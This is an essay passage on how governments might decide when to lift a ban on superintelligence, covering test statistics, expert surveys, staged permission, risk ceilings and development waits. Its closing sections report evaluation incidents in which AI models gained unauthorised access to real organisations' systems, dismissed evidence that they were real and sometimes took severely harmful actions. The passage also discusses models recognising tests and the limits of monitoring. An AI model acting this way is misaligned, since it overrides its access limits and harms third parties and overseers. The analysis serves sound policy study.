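Tests can reduce dependence on theory, but they are weak evidence against rare disasters. Suppose n independent trials each have the same chance q of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ, which equals 5% when q is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for q is therefore about 3/n, because if the risk were higher, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for more than 30 cases, to surgeons who have never had a complication.

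Three hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a risk of up to 1%. A developer would need 30,000 such trials to lower that limit to one in 10,000. The drug in the earlier example kills one patient in 5,000, but a trial of 1,000 patients without a death would still be compatible with a risk up to 15 times that high.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) applied similar reasoning to software that could kill people. A commonly quoted standard for civil airliners allows less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

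Nobody can demonstrate that level of reliability by running the software and watching for failures. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a program has run for some time without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch it run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge helps only if it is very strong. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before the test begins that the software will run that long.

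Almost two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that engineers who run them have to worry about whether the simulator and the method for spotting failures can be trusted. They also complained that readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone can establish about software, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect. Very high confidence may be possible, but most of it would have to come from understanding how the system works.

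### Why successive releases are not independent trials

A developer might argue that its last ten models were all safe, so the next one probably will be too. Littlewood and Strigini considered the same argument about a method for developing software. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started out knowing nothing about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

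Ten safe releases would justify about 92% confidence that the eleventh will be safe. To reach 99%, the developer would need 98 safe releases, and to reach 99.99%, it would need 9,998.

Even these figures are too generous for superintelligence, because the formula requires independent trials of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, so they can't tell how far an old product's record applies to a new one. The problem is worse for a superintelligent system, because an ability that none of its predecessors had might be what makes it uncontrollable.

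Running many copies doesn't provide independent trials either. Copies of one model have the same weights, so a situation that makes one fail may make all of them fail. Using separately designed models would help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every team's program.

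Test conditions also have to resemble real use, which they don't if the system can recognise a test. And if the first serious failure kills everyone, anyone who checks the record will find no serious failures. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same problem in the collider argument.

Reviewers must therefore rely heavily on expert judgement as well as tests. In the 2026 study of safety decisions, Barrett and colleagues note that regulators routinely license some unbuilt designs because they can rely on similar predecessors and mature theory. A superintelligence would have neither, so reviewers could judge only the quality of the reasoning and of the process by which experts reached agreement, which Barrett and colleagues compare to peer review and scientific consensus. A consensus may be the best guide available, but it can't reliably distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

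Engineers sometimes avoid this difficulty by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline under which assessors never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looks. Separate protection systems must provide the rest of the plant's safety. The rule is sensible for a reactor because a reactor doesn't try to defeat its safeguards. It would help with a superintelligent system only if the safeguards still worked against a system cleverer than the people who built them.

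### Whether a high margin is a permanent ban

If the loss is large enough, the required confidence approaches 100%, which no evidence can provide. Critics can then object that the government's supposed safety test is really a permanent ban on superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar worry in their case study of a fictional robotics company. If the available tests have fundamental limits, a decision to collect more evidence could be the first of an endless series, and at some point someone would have to choose while still unsure.

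A cruder form of the objection is that this kind of caution would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that even a small chance of a big enough disaster deserves attention. It answers a similar worry about tiny probabilities by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. These are good answers to the crude objection, but they don't show that a safe superintelligence could ever pass the test.

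A better reply is to tie the margin to a stated loss and a stated gain. As long as the loss is finite and the gain is more than zero, the threshold is below 100%. Suppose a government counts only the deaths of people alive today, so the loss is eight billion lives. Suppose also that one more year of work would make the system certainly safe, and that a safe system would prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths that now occur each year. The loss is then about 129 times the gain, and the threshold is 99.2%, which allows a risk of about one in 130. That standard is demanding but not obviously unachievable. If the work would take ten years, the gain from deploying now would be 620 million lives, and the threshold would fall to about 93%.

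A rule for how much confidence an irreversible decision requires has to account for the potential gain as well as the harm. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues considered a limit based only on harm, set for illustration at 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument was flawed and disaster followed could be no more than about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They found no plausible set of numbers that met the limit without substantial further argument. Applied to superintelligence, a limit like this would come close to a permanent ban, because it would stay the same however many lives a safe system could save.

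If counting future generations makes the loss a million times larger while the gain stays at 62 million lives, the tolerable risk falls to about one in 130 million, a level of safety nobody could demonstrate. But waiting may endanger future generations too. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from other causes is again 0.1% a year, and a safe superintelligence would reduce it to zero. A year's delay then carries an expected loss of 0.1% of everything a catastrophe would destroy. The loss from a failed deployment is therefore about 1,000 times the gain from deploying a year sooner, and the required confidence is 99.9%, however many descendants one counts. The weak point is the assumption that superintelligence would remove the other dangers. If it wouldn't, the gain shrinks and the required confidence rises again.

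The objection is therefore wrong in principle, though it could still be right in practice. Even if 99.99% is the correct threshold for the stated loss and gain, scientists might have no way to show that a system meets it, especially after allowing for flaws in their own arguments. The ban would then last until their methods improved, and they might never improve enough. Littlewood and Strigini considered the same choice for critical software. They argued that people can decline to deploy it or set a less stringent requirement, provided they treat the weaker requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the evidence to justify it.

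## Lifting a ban when the consensus itself fluctuates

A government that has decided how much agreement to require must also decide what counts as reaching it. Suppose a law ends the ban on superintelligence the first time a survey finds that 95% of the relevant scientists expect the system to be safe. If the next survey finds only 70%, a company may already have deployed the system. The ban therefore depends on the highest survey result, and the highest of ten results is usually well above the average. How dangerous this is depends on why the results vary.

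### When opinion follows the evidence

The rule works well if the law tracks the experts' probability that the system is safe and the experts are *well calibrated*, meaning that 95% of the claims they hold with 95% confidence are true. They also have to update so that their confidence today equals the average of what it might be next year. A government that lifts the ban when such experts reach 95% confidence will be wrong in about 5% of cases, however often it asks them.

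Experts who start out 50% confident that a system is safe will reach 95% confidence no more than about 53% of the time (0.5/0.95). If they reached it more often, their average future confidence would be above 50%, so they should have started higher. Unsafe systems account for fewer than three of those 53 percentage points.

This limit follows from a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. In gambling terms, a player in a fair game has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten, however long the game lasts. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the limit "quite tight" in practice. The true chance is lower if confidence jumps past the bar. For example, one decisive experiment that moved the experts from 50% to either 0% or 100% would take them past 95% only half the time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026)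 gives a formula for the difference between the limit and the true chance.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, offers a related rule of thumb: nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their confidence in something will later double. A commenter on the essay applied this rule to repeated swings. If experts update properly, their confidence will fall from 95% to 90% at most half the time, because that fall doubles their doubt. The chance that it goes from 90% to 95% and back five times in a row is about 2%. If expert confidence keeps crossing the bar and falling back, something other than evidence is probably moving it.

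Calibration also depends on the experts' starting assumptions. *Optional stopping* means looking at the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. In a 2014 simulation, Jeffrey Rouder generated 40,000 sets of data and stopped adding to each one when the odds reached ten to one for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. The stated odds still matched how often each hypothesis was true. Etz (2016) summarised this result approvingly in *Optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians*. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) replied in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that the odds can stop matching when researchers choose their starting assumptions for convenience rather than because they believe them.

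Nobody knows how confident experts should be at the start that a superintelligence is safe, and a wrong starting point would do similar damage. Suppose they start at 50% when only one in ten such systems is safe. By the time they reach 95%, the correct figure is about 68%, so nearly a third of the systems they clear at that point would be unsafe.

People also tend to change their minds too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compared how far forecasters' probabilities moved with how much their uncertainty fell. The two should be equal on average, but among more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, movement was 20% too high. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Both habits are a problem for a rule that lifts a ban the first time opinion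 crosses a threshold. A run of mildly encouraging papers could push opinion over the threshold, and a serious contrary result might then move it too little.

### When the survey is wrong

Survey results can also change when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose true agreement stays at 80%, and survey errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points. About 7% of surveys will then show 95% agreement or more. If the government runs an independent survey every year and lifts the ban after the first one that reaches 95%, the ban has about a 50% chance of ending within ten years and an 87% chance within thirty.

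These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If errors are independent and the surveys continue long enough, one will eventually pass. A higher bar would not solve the problem in this example. Even if the law required unanimity, at least one of ten surveys would reach it about 21% of the time (counting any reading above 100% as 100%). To cut that chance to 5%, the bar would have to be about 106%.

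Ten points is large compared with sampling error, since a random sample of 100 scientists would have a standard deviation of only four points, and a larger sample would have less. But the choice of whom to ask can matter far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard put the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40–60%. AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to a self-selected audience and partly to differences in wording, answer format and date. An event audience is not a scientific panel, but a law would still have to define the relevant scientists, and the measured consensus would depend on that definition.

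A small change in opinion can cause a large change in the share of people who pass a cutoff. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks specialists for forecasts about AI, repeated a question about AI's impact after nine months for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' average answer on a ten-level scale rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but the share who thought AI would most likely be comparable to "the technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. A consensus condition also depends on a share, which could jump in the same way if many scientists were close to calling a system safe.

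*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, which a headcount leaves out.

### How clinical trials handle repeated checks

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how repeated tests raise the chance of a false positive. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the short note that later brought the problem to doctors' attention. If researchers test at the usual 5% level ten times as the data come in, a useless treatment has nearly a 20% chance of appearing to work at least once. The chance would be 40% if the tests were independent,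 but each one reuses data from earlier patients. Testing at the stricter 1.07% level each time brings the overall chance back to 5%.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that early checks of a clinical trial's results should be much stricter than later ones. Early results come from fewer patients, so they are more likely to be flukes. For a trial with five checks, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives a required p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme if the treatment does nothing) of 0.000005 at the first check and 0.0417 at the last. A law on superintelligence could likewise require near-unanimity among scientists to lift the ban soon after it begins, and somewhat less agreement when there is more evidence.

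The comparison is imperfect because a ban, unlike a trial, may have no planned end. If the standard became easier every year indefinitely, the total chance of a mistake would keep growing. A government could cap that total at 5% by allotting half of it to the first survey, half of the remainder to the second, and so on, but each survey would then have to meet a stricter standard than the one before.

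McPherson also wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of their checks in advance, which is easier to copy. A ban that did the same for surveys would prevent a developer from commissioning them until one gave the result the developer wanted.

### Requiring agreement to last

The simplest protection is to require several passing surveys in a row. In the table below, the middle column uses the earlier example, in which true agreement is 80%. The last column shows the downside of each rule when true agreement is 97%, assuming the same survey error.

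| Rule | Chance of ending the ban within ten years at 80% agreement | Average wait at 97% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One passing survey | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Two in a row | 4% | 4.7 years |
| Three in a row | 0.2% | 9.9 years |

Requiring two in a row seems worthwhile, since waiting three extra years prevents most accidental clearances. Requiring three in a row adds another five years for a much smaller gain. Better surveys would shorten the wait under any of these rules, and they would cost little compared with a delay of several years.

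Setting a minimum length for the ban is a weaker remedy. If a law forbids any survey before 2036, the same accidents can begin in 2036. The delay helps only if scientists use it to improve their evidence or their surveys.

The figures in the table assume that each year's error is independent of the last. In practice, the same misleading question might appear every year, or the same critics might decline to answer. The next table keeps the total error variance fixed but changes how much of it repeats from year to year.

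| Part of the error that repeats every year | At least one pass in ten years | Two passes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4% |
| Half | 30% | 8% |
| All | 7% | 7% |

When errors carry over from one survey to the next, at least one accidental pass becomes less likely, because there are fewer independent chances for one to occur. But the second survey also becomes less useful as a check. If the whole error carries over, a mistaken pass will be repeated the next year, so requiring two passes in a row adds no protection.

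Some shared errors would not appear in the surveys. If every scientist relied on a safety test that the system could recognise, accurate surveys could show for ten years in a row that 97% of scientists agreed the system was safe when it was not.

### Second reviews and second votes

A government could ask another group to check the verdict. The FDA used to require two well-controlled trials for most drugs. If a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial, it has a one in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent ones.

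The agency has now relaxed this rule. Vinay Prasad, who had earlier counted medical reversals, and Martin Makary, the agency's commissioner, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that a single trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Makary argued that one trial can have the same statistical power as two, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. He is right about random error, which a larger trial reduces. But adding patients doesn't correct a flawed design, whereas a separate team might design its trial differently. STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* quoted the objection that two independently conducted trials "obviously" increase confidence.

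Second reviews of AI systems could easily lack that independence. Suppose each of two reviews has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe system. If there is a 5% chance that a flaw in the developer's data misleads every reviewer, both will pass it about 5.3% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if the reviews were independent, and adding more reviews could not bring the figure below 5%. The second team therefore needs its own tests and its own access to the system. A regulator could also estimate how often reviewers miss the same faults by giving them weaker models in which another team has secretly planted some.

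To amend one of Sweden's fundamental laws, its parliament, the Riksdag, must adopt the same text twice, with an election in between. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* explains that this allows time for reflection. The Riksdag has also given first approval to requiring a two-thirds majority in the second vote. That change still needs a second vote after the 2026 election.

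Elections can stop a change that legislators have already approved once. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* recounts how Belgium's parliament held a first vote in 1965 on reforms to ease tensions between French and Dutch speakers. The governing coalition then lost its supermajority, its new partner opposed the reforms, and the second vote did not take place. A later parliament passed a major reform in 1970.

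Belgian politicians also found a way around the rule. After the 2010 election, they added a temporary clause to the constitution that let the sitting parliament make a list of reforms without another election. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, noted in its *Opinion on the Revision of the Constitution* that very few other constitutions require an intervening election, and concluded that this is not a minimum requirement for democracy. A government that feared losing an AI race would have a stronger motive to skip the election than the Belgian politicians had.

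An election would be a good test of public support for lifting a ban on superintelligence, which the Statement also requires, but a poor test of the science. Voters can replace the legislators who trusted a safety verdict, but they can't discover that the tests behind it were flawed. If both parliaments rely on the same verdict, they will probably both approve a system that deceived its evaluators. The law could require scientists using different methods to reach a new verdict before the second vote. This would catch mistakes specific to one laboratory or one kind of test, but probably not a false theory that the whole field accepts.

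## Permission granted in stages

A government could let a developer take one limited step, study the results and then decide about the next, rather than choose between a complete ban and complete permission. This is attractive when some of the evidence can come only from the system itself. But it works only if people can survive a mistake at each step, and if what they learn at one step still holds at the next.

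### A cap that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) work out what the best rule of this kind would look like. They distinguish two ways of learning about a technology. People learn *by doing* when they scale it up and watch the effects, which risks scaling up something dangerous that nobody can scale down again. People learn *by waiting* when they hold it at its present scale and find out more as time passes, for instance because a side effect is slow to appear, but this delays the benefits.

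In their model, a firm chooses a technology level in each period, and the level can never fall. A higher level brings society larger gains if the technology is good and larger losses if it is bad. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to go ahead, because it bears only part of the harm or takes an outsized share of the gains. The regulator can tax or forbid anything, but it doesn't know what the firm might learn or exactly how keen the firm is.

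The best rule is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using its own information, and makes that path a cap. The firm may never exceed the cap, and it pays nothing as long as it stays at or below it. Suppose a regulator lets a company run 1,000 copies of a system in January. The cap rises to 10,000 if the evidence in June is good and stays at 1,000 if it is bad. The cap never falls, because the model assumes that nobody can undo what the firm has already done.

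They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that no other rule does better in its own least favourable case. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no rule can do better than the regulator's preferred path, so no guarantee can exceed that path's value. If the firm knows more, it will sometimes choose to stay below the cap. Since the firm is keener to proceed than society is, any news bad enough to slow it down would make society want to slow down too, so the firm's extra knowledge can only help. The result still holds if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer.

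If there are finitely many technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only *time-consistent* rule with this guarantee. Time-consistent means that the regulator never reaches a point where it would clearly do better to abandon the rest of the rule. This matters because developers won't believe in a rule that the government will want to break. If a government promised to hold a fixed cap until 2035 and strong evidence of safety arrived in 2031, it would be tempted to break the promise. A cap that moves with the evidence removes that temptation, at least for a government that wants what society wants.

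This is a strong argument for staged permission, but its "worst case" guarantee covers only what the firm might know and want. For the danger of the technology, it relies on the regulator's own probabilities. A regulator who is wrongly 99% sure that a system is safe will set a high cap, which the firm can lawfully reach. If scientists then revise their verdict, the cap stops rising, but the firm keeps the level it has reached. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out competition. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

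Earlier economists modelled one kind of learning at a time. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), society learns about the risks as time passes, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) contrasts this with a model by Joshua Gans in which people learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. The right pace for deploying superintelligence therefore depends partly on how much of the evidence can come only from use.

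*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why the cap should be a hard limit rather than a tax. It considers technologies whose harm would come as a rare disaster, so each month without one makes the developer a little more confident. Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an unsafe system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each month. After a year without a disaster, the developer should be 78% confident that the system is safe. The developer may then carry on and pay the tax, even though society, which bears more of the harm, would want it to stop. In the worst case, there is no limit to how badly society can do under such a tax. A hard cap stops the developer however optimistic it has become. The paper adds that the cap should move only when the regulator's beliefs change, not just because the developer is confident.

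### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A *risk ceiling* limits how much danger developers can create, whereas a speed limit restricts how far they can go in a given time. *How to pace the US frontier*, by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, includes a risk ceiling among four options for slowing American developers. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would then cap a weighted average of their estimates. The group gives the example of a 1% cap per company per month.

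The cap of 1% a month is less strict than it looks, because three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. The group started from a similar total. It supposed, for the sake of example, that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group admits that the cap is enormously high by the standards of other industries. Per hour, it is about 14,000 times the one-in-a-billion limit for airliners. But the group thinks companies might find even this cap extremely difficult to meet.

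A ceiling on risk has some advantages over a fixed limit on computing power for research. It allows fast progress when the safety case is strong, and it gives a company a reason to withdraw a model it catches misbehaving. A fixed limit gains most of its extra time early, when the systems are weak and extra time is least useful. But a ceiling needs assessors who can tell a 1% risk from a 3% one, and for a catastrophe that has never happened, their estimates would mostly be judgement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

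Could a government promise a ceiling like this and also promise not to delay AI for too long? Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, danger has two sources. *State hazard* comes from operating a model of a given ability, and it accumulates for as long as the model runs. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the developer advances rather than how fast. Safety research reduces both:

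hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Slowing down can therefore increase the danger, which its supporters may overlook. If people don't use the extra time to learn, the total step hazard stays the same and the total state hazard rises, because they spend longer with each model. For the same reason, dividing one large step into ten small ones doesn't by itself reduce the risk.

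Gan assumes that a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the regulator can allow a year of delay. The test of whether the two promises are compatible then runs as follows:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. (This is a rate, so it can exceed one. A catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average.)
2. The ceiling in the scenario is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Safety research has to reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes 5.8 halvings.
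3. If a developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. The whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months.
4. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.

Both promises can hold only if safety research is at least about 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. Below that level, pausing or reordering the work doesn't help, because the developer can't produce the knowledge in time. Even 57% may not be enough, because a developer who devotes everything to safety for 30 months never builds the final model.

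Gan also describes a policy that would keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The developer stops advancing for a year, puts all its computing power into safety, and then follows the full-speed path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, the developer needs only an eighth of its machines to follow that path, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety research. At the 69% level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, losing 13% of the value of five years of service. In the companion paper, Gan finds that if developers divert computing power from customers to safety without delaying any stage of development, the risk falls only from 75% to 51%, though customers lose much less.

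Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example and chose others for illustration, so none of these figures is a measurement. The most important input, the productivity of safety research, comes from assuming that a particular year-long pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan mentions that surveyed AI researchers gave much lower median estimates of the risk, from 5% to 10%. The 57% and 69% figures would stay the same with a lower starting risk, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

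The contrast between 8% and 75% is best read as an illustration of how much the timing of safety work could matter. It also shows that a government could keep its promise and still accept a lot of danger. The 8% risk is about ten times the one in 130 calculated earlier for a government that counts only people alive today and expects one more year of work to make the system safe.

It would make more sense to tie each stage to what the systems can do than to the calendar. In Gan's full-speed case, capability rises through the upper half of its range in about the last three of the 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months. Reviewers who met every six months would have little to do for most of the period and could miss the most dangerous part.

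### Staging in practice

The leading developers already tie some safeguards to capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all list abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, and call for stronger protections when a model approaches or acquires them. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. OpenAI's framework, as updated in April 2025, has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

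These frameworks are a weak form of staged permission, because the company that wants to proceed usually decides whether it may. They tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in terms others could measure. They are least developed on loss of control, where companies mostly describe research they still have to do. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone.

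Another weakness is that a threshold based only on abilities evaluators have observed takes effect after the dangerous model exists. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research also counts what the company expects, which is why the company could declare it met on 10 November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

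This seems the right way to use a threshold if the next step might be irreversible. But outsiders can check a test result more easily than a forecast, so a company that wanted to go faster could forecast slower progress and stay below the threshold for longer.

Developers can also limit who uses a model. Scientific American reported that in 2026 Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos to the public because, the company said, the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. A restricted release gives the developer time to study a model while fewer people can misuse it. But it does not restrict the developer's own use of the model, and if each model helps to build the next, the point of no return may come during that use.

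### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting that kind of internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

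In November, Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but outlined a law that would include a speed limit. Developers would have to wait after training a frontier model before using it to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) in *AI* gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, a delay Amodei called "very substantial", quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks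 a speed limit*.

The AI Futures Project suggests a similar rule with a much longer wait. Companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. Customers would then probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it for that purpose, reversing the usual order of the stages. In Gan's scenario, delaying the final stage by a year would require an even longer wait.

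| Rule or scenario | Wait before a developer uses a new model for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary experiment | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days |
| AI Futures Project's example | 9 months |
| Lag that delays the final stage by a year in Gan's scenario | 21 months |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14 days. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver has to stop. He had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow down to 50 km/h, which he considers inadequate, but now thinks 85 is more accurate.

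Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude models remain once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. But the longer waits would probably delay progress by less than that, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. If Amodei is right about how much time alignment research needs, the proposed waits alone look too short.

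A short wait could still be a useful checkpoint, since evaluators would have two or three months to examine a model before it started to influence its successors. They would need the power to extend the wait if they found a problem, because otherwise the developer could proceed when it ended, regardless of their findings.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician whom Scientific American quoted on an earlier Anthropic proposal for a brake, put the chance of any slowdown at zero because rivals would refuse to join. That is too confident, but a voluntary wait by only one company would do little to restrain the others.

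### When a test is not contained

Staged permission depends on people being able to contain a system while they study it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic's fuller account in September added a fourth incident.

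All four incidents happened during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were far from superintelligent, and a properly isolated environment would probably have prevented the incidents. But Anthropic regularly runs these tests before releasing a model, which is when a staged system should be at its safest.

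The investigation was also slow to find one incident, which dated from January. Anthropic discovered it only in August, because its first search had missed some of the records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. By August, the company had developed several newer models. Under a staged permission, the regulator could have approved the next step without knowing that the previous one had gone wrong.

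Anthropic's interpretation also changed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also admitted that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Researchers re-ran parts of the case that worried Anthropic most, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

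Some of the evidence was reassuring. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the exercise itself. It also found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. The incidents were failures of judgement and containment rather than attempts to escape human control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given that model internet access, so better isolation alone is not enough to prevent such actions.

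A calculation shows why a leak matters so much. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a gain of 100, a loss of 1,000 and 95% confidence in safety, scientists can learn more only from a pilot at a tenth of full scale. The pilot reduces the gain by 9. If the system is unsafe, the pilot causes a loss of 100 and has an 80% chance of revealing the danger. If it doesn't reveal the danger, full deployment follows and the total loss is 1,000.

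| | Value at 95% confidence | Confidence needed to beat refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy at full scale now | 45 | 91% |
| Pilot that contains an unsafe system | 72.5 | 75% |
| Pilot from which an unsafe system always escapes | 36.5 | 92% |

A contained pilot is much better than immediate deployment, but a pilot that contains nothing is slightly worse, because it delays the benefits without preventing any harm. The last column shows a more serious problem: a government that trusts the containment would reasonably approve a pilot at 80% confidence, but if the containment fails, it should have required 92%. People accept weaker evidence for a step they think is limited, so a leak can do more harm than if there had been no pilot.

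### Evidence that doesn't carry over

A developer can contain a model perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusions from testing it. The usual worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would outside one. In the 2026 incidents, the models instead acted as though real systems were part of a test. In both cases, a model's behaviour depends partly on what it takes its situation to be, which evaluators can't easily control.

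Anthropic ran into this problem when it built a simulation of the worst incident to test whether newer models had improved. The original model, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% might reflect a dangerous tendency or might largely reflect a correct guess that nobody could get hurt. Anthropic is rightly cautious about applying the result to the real world.

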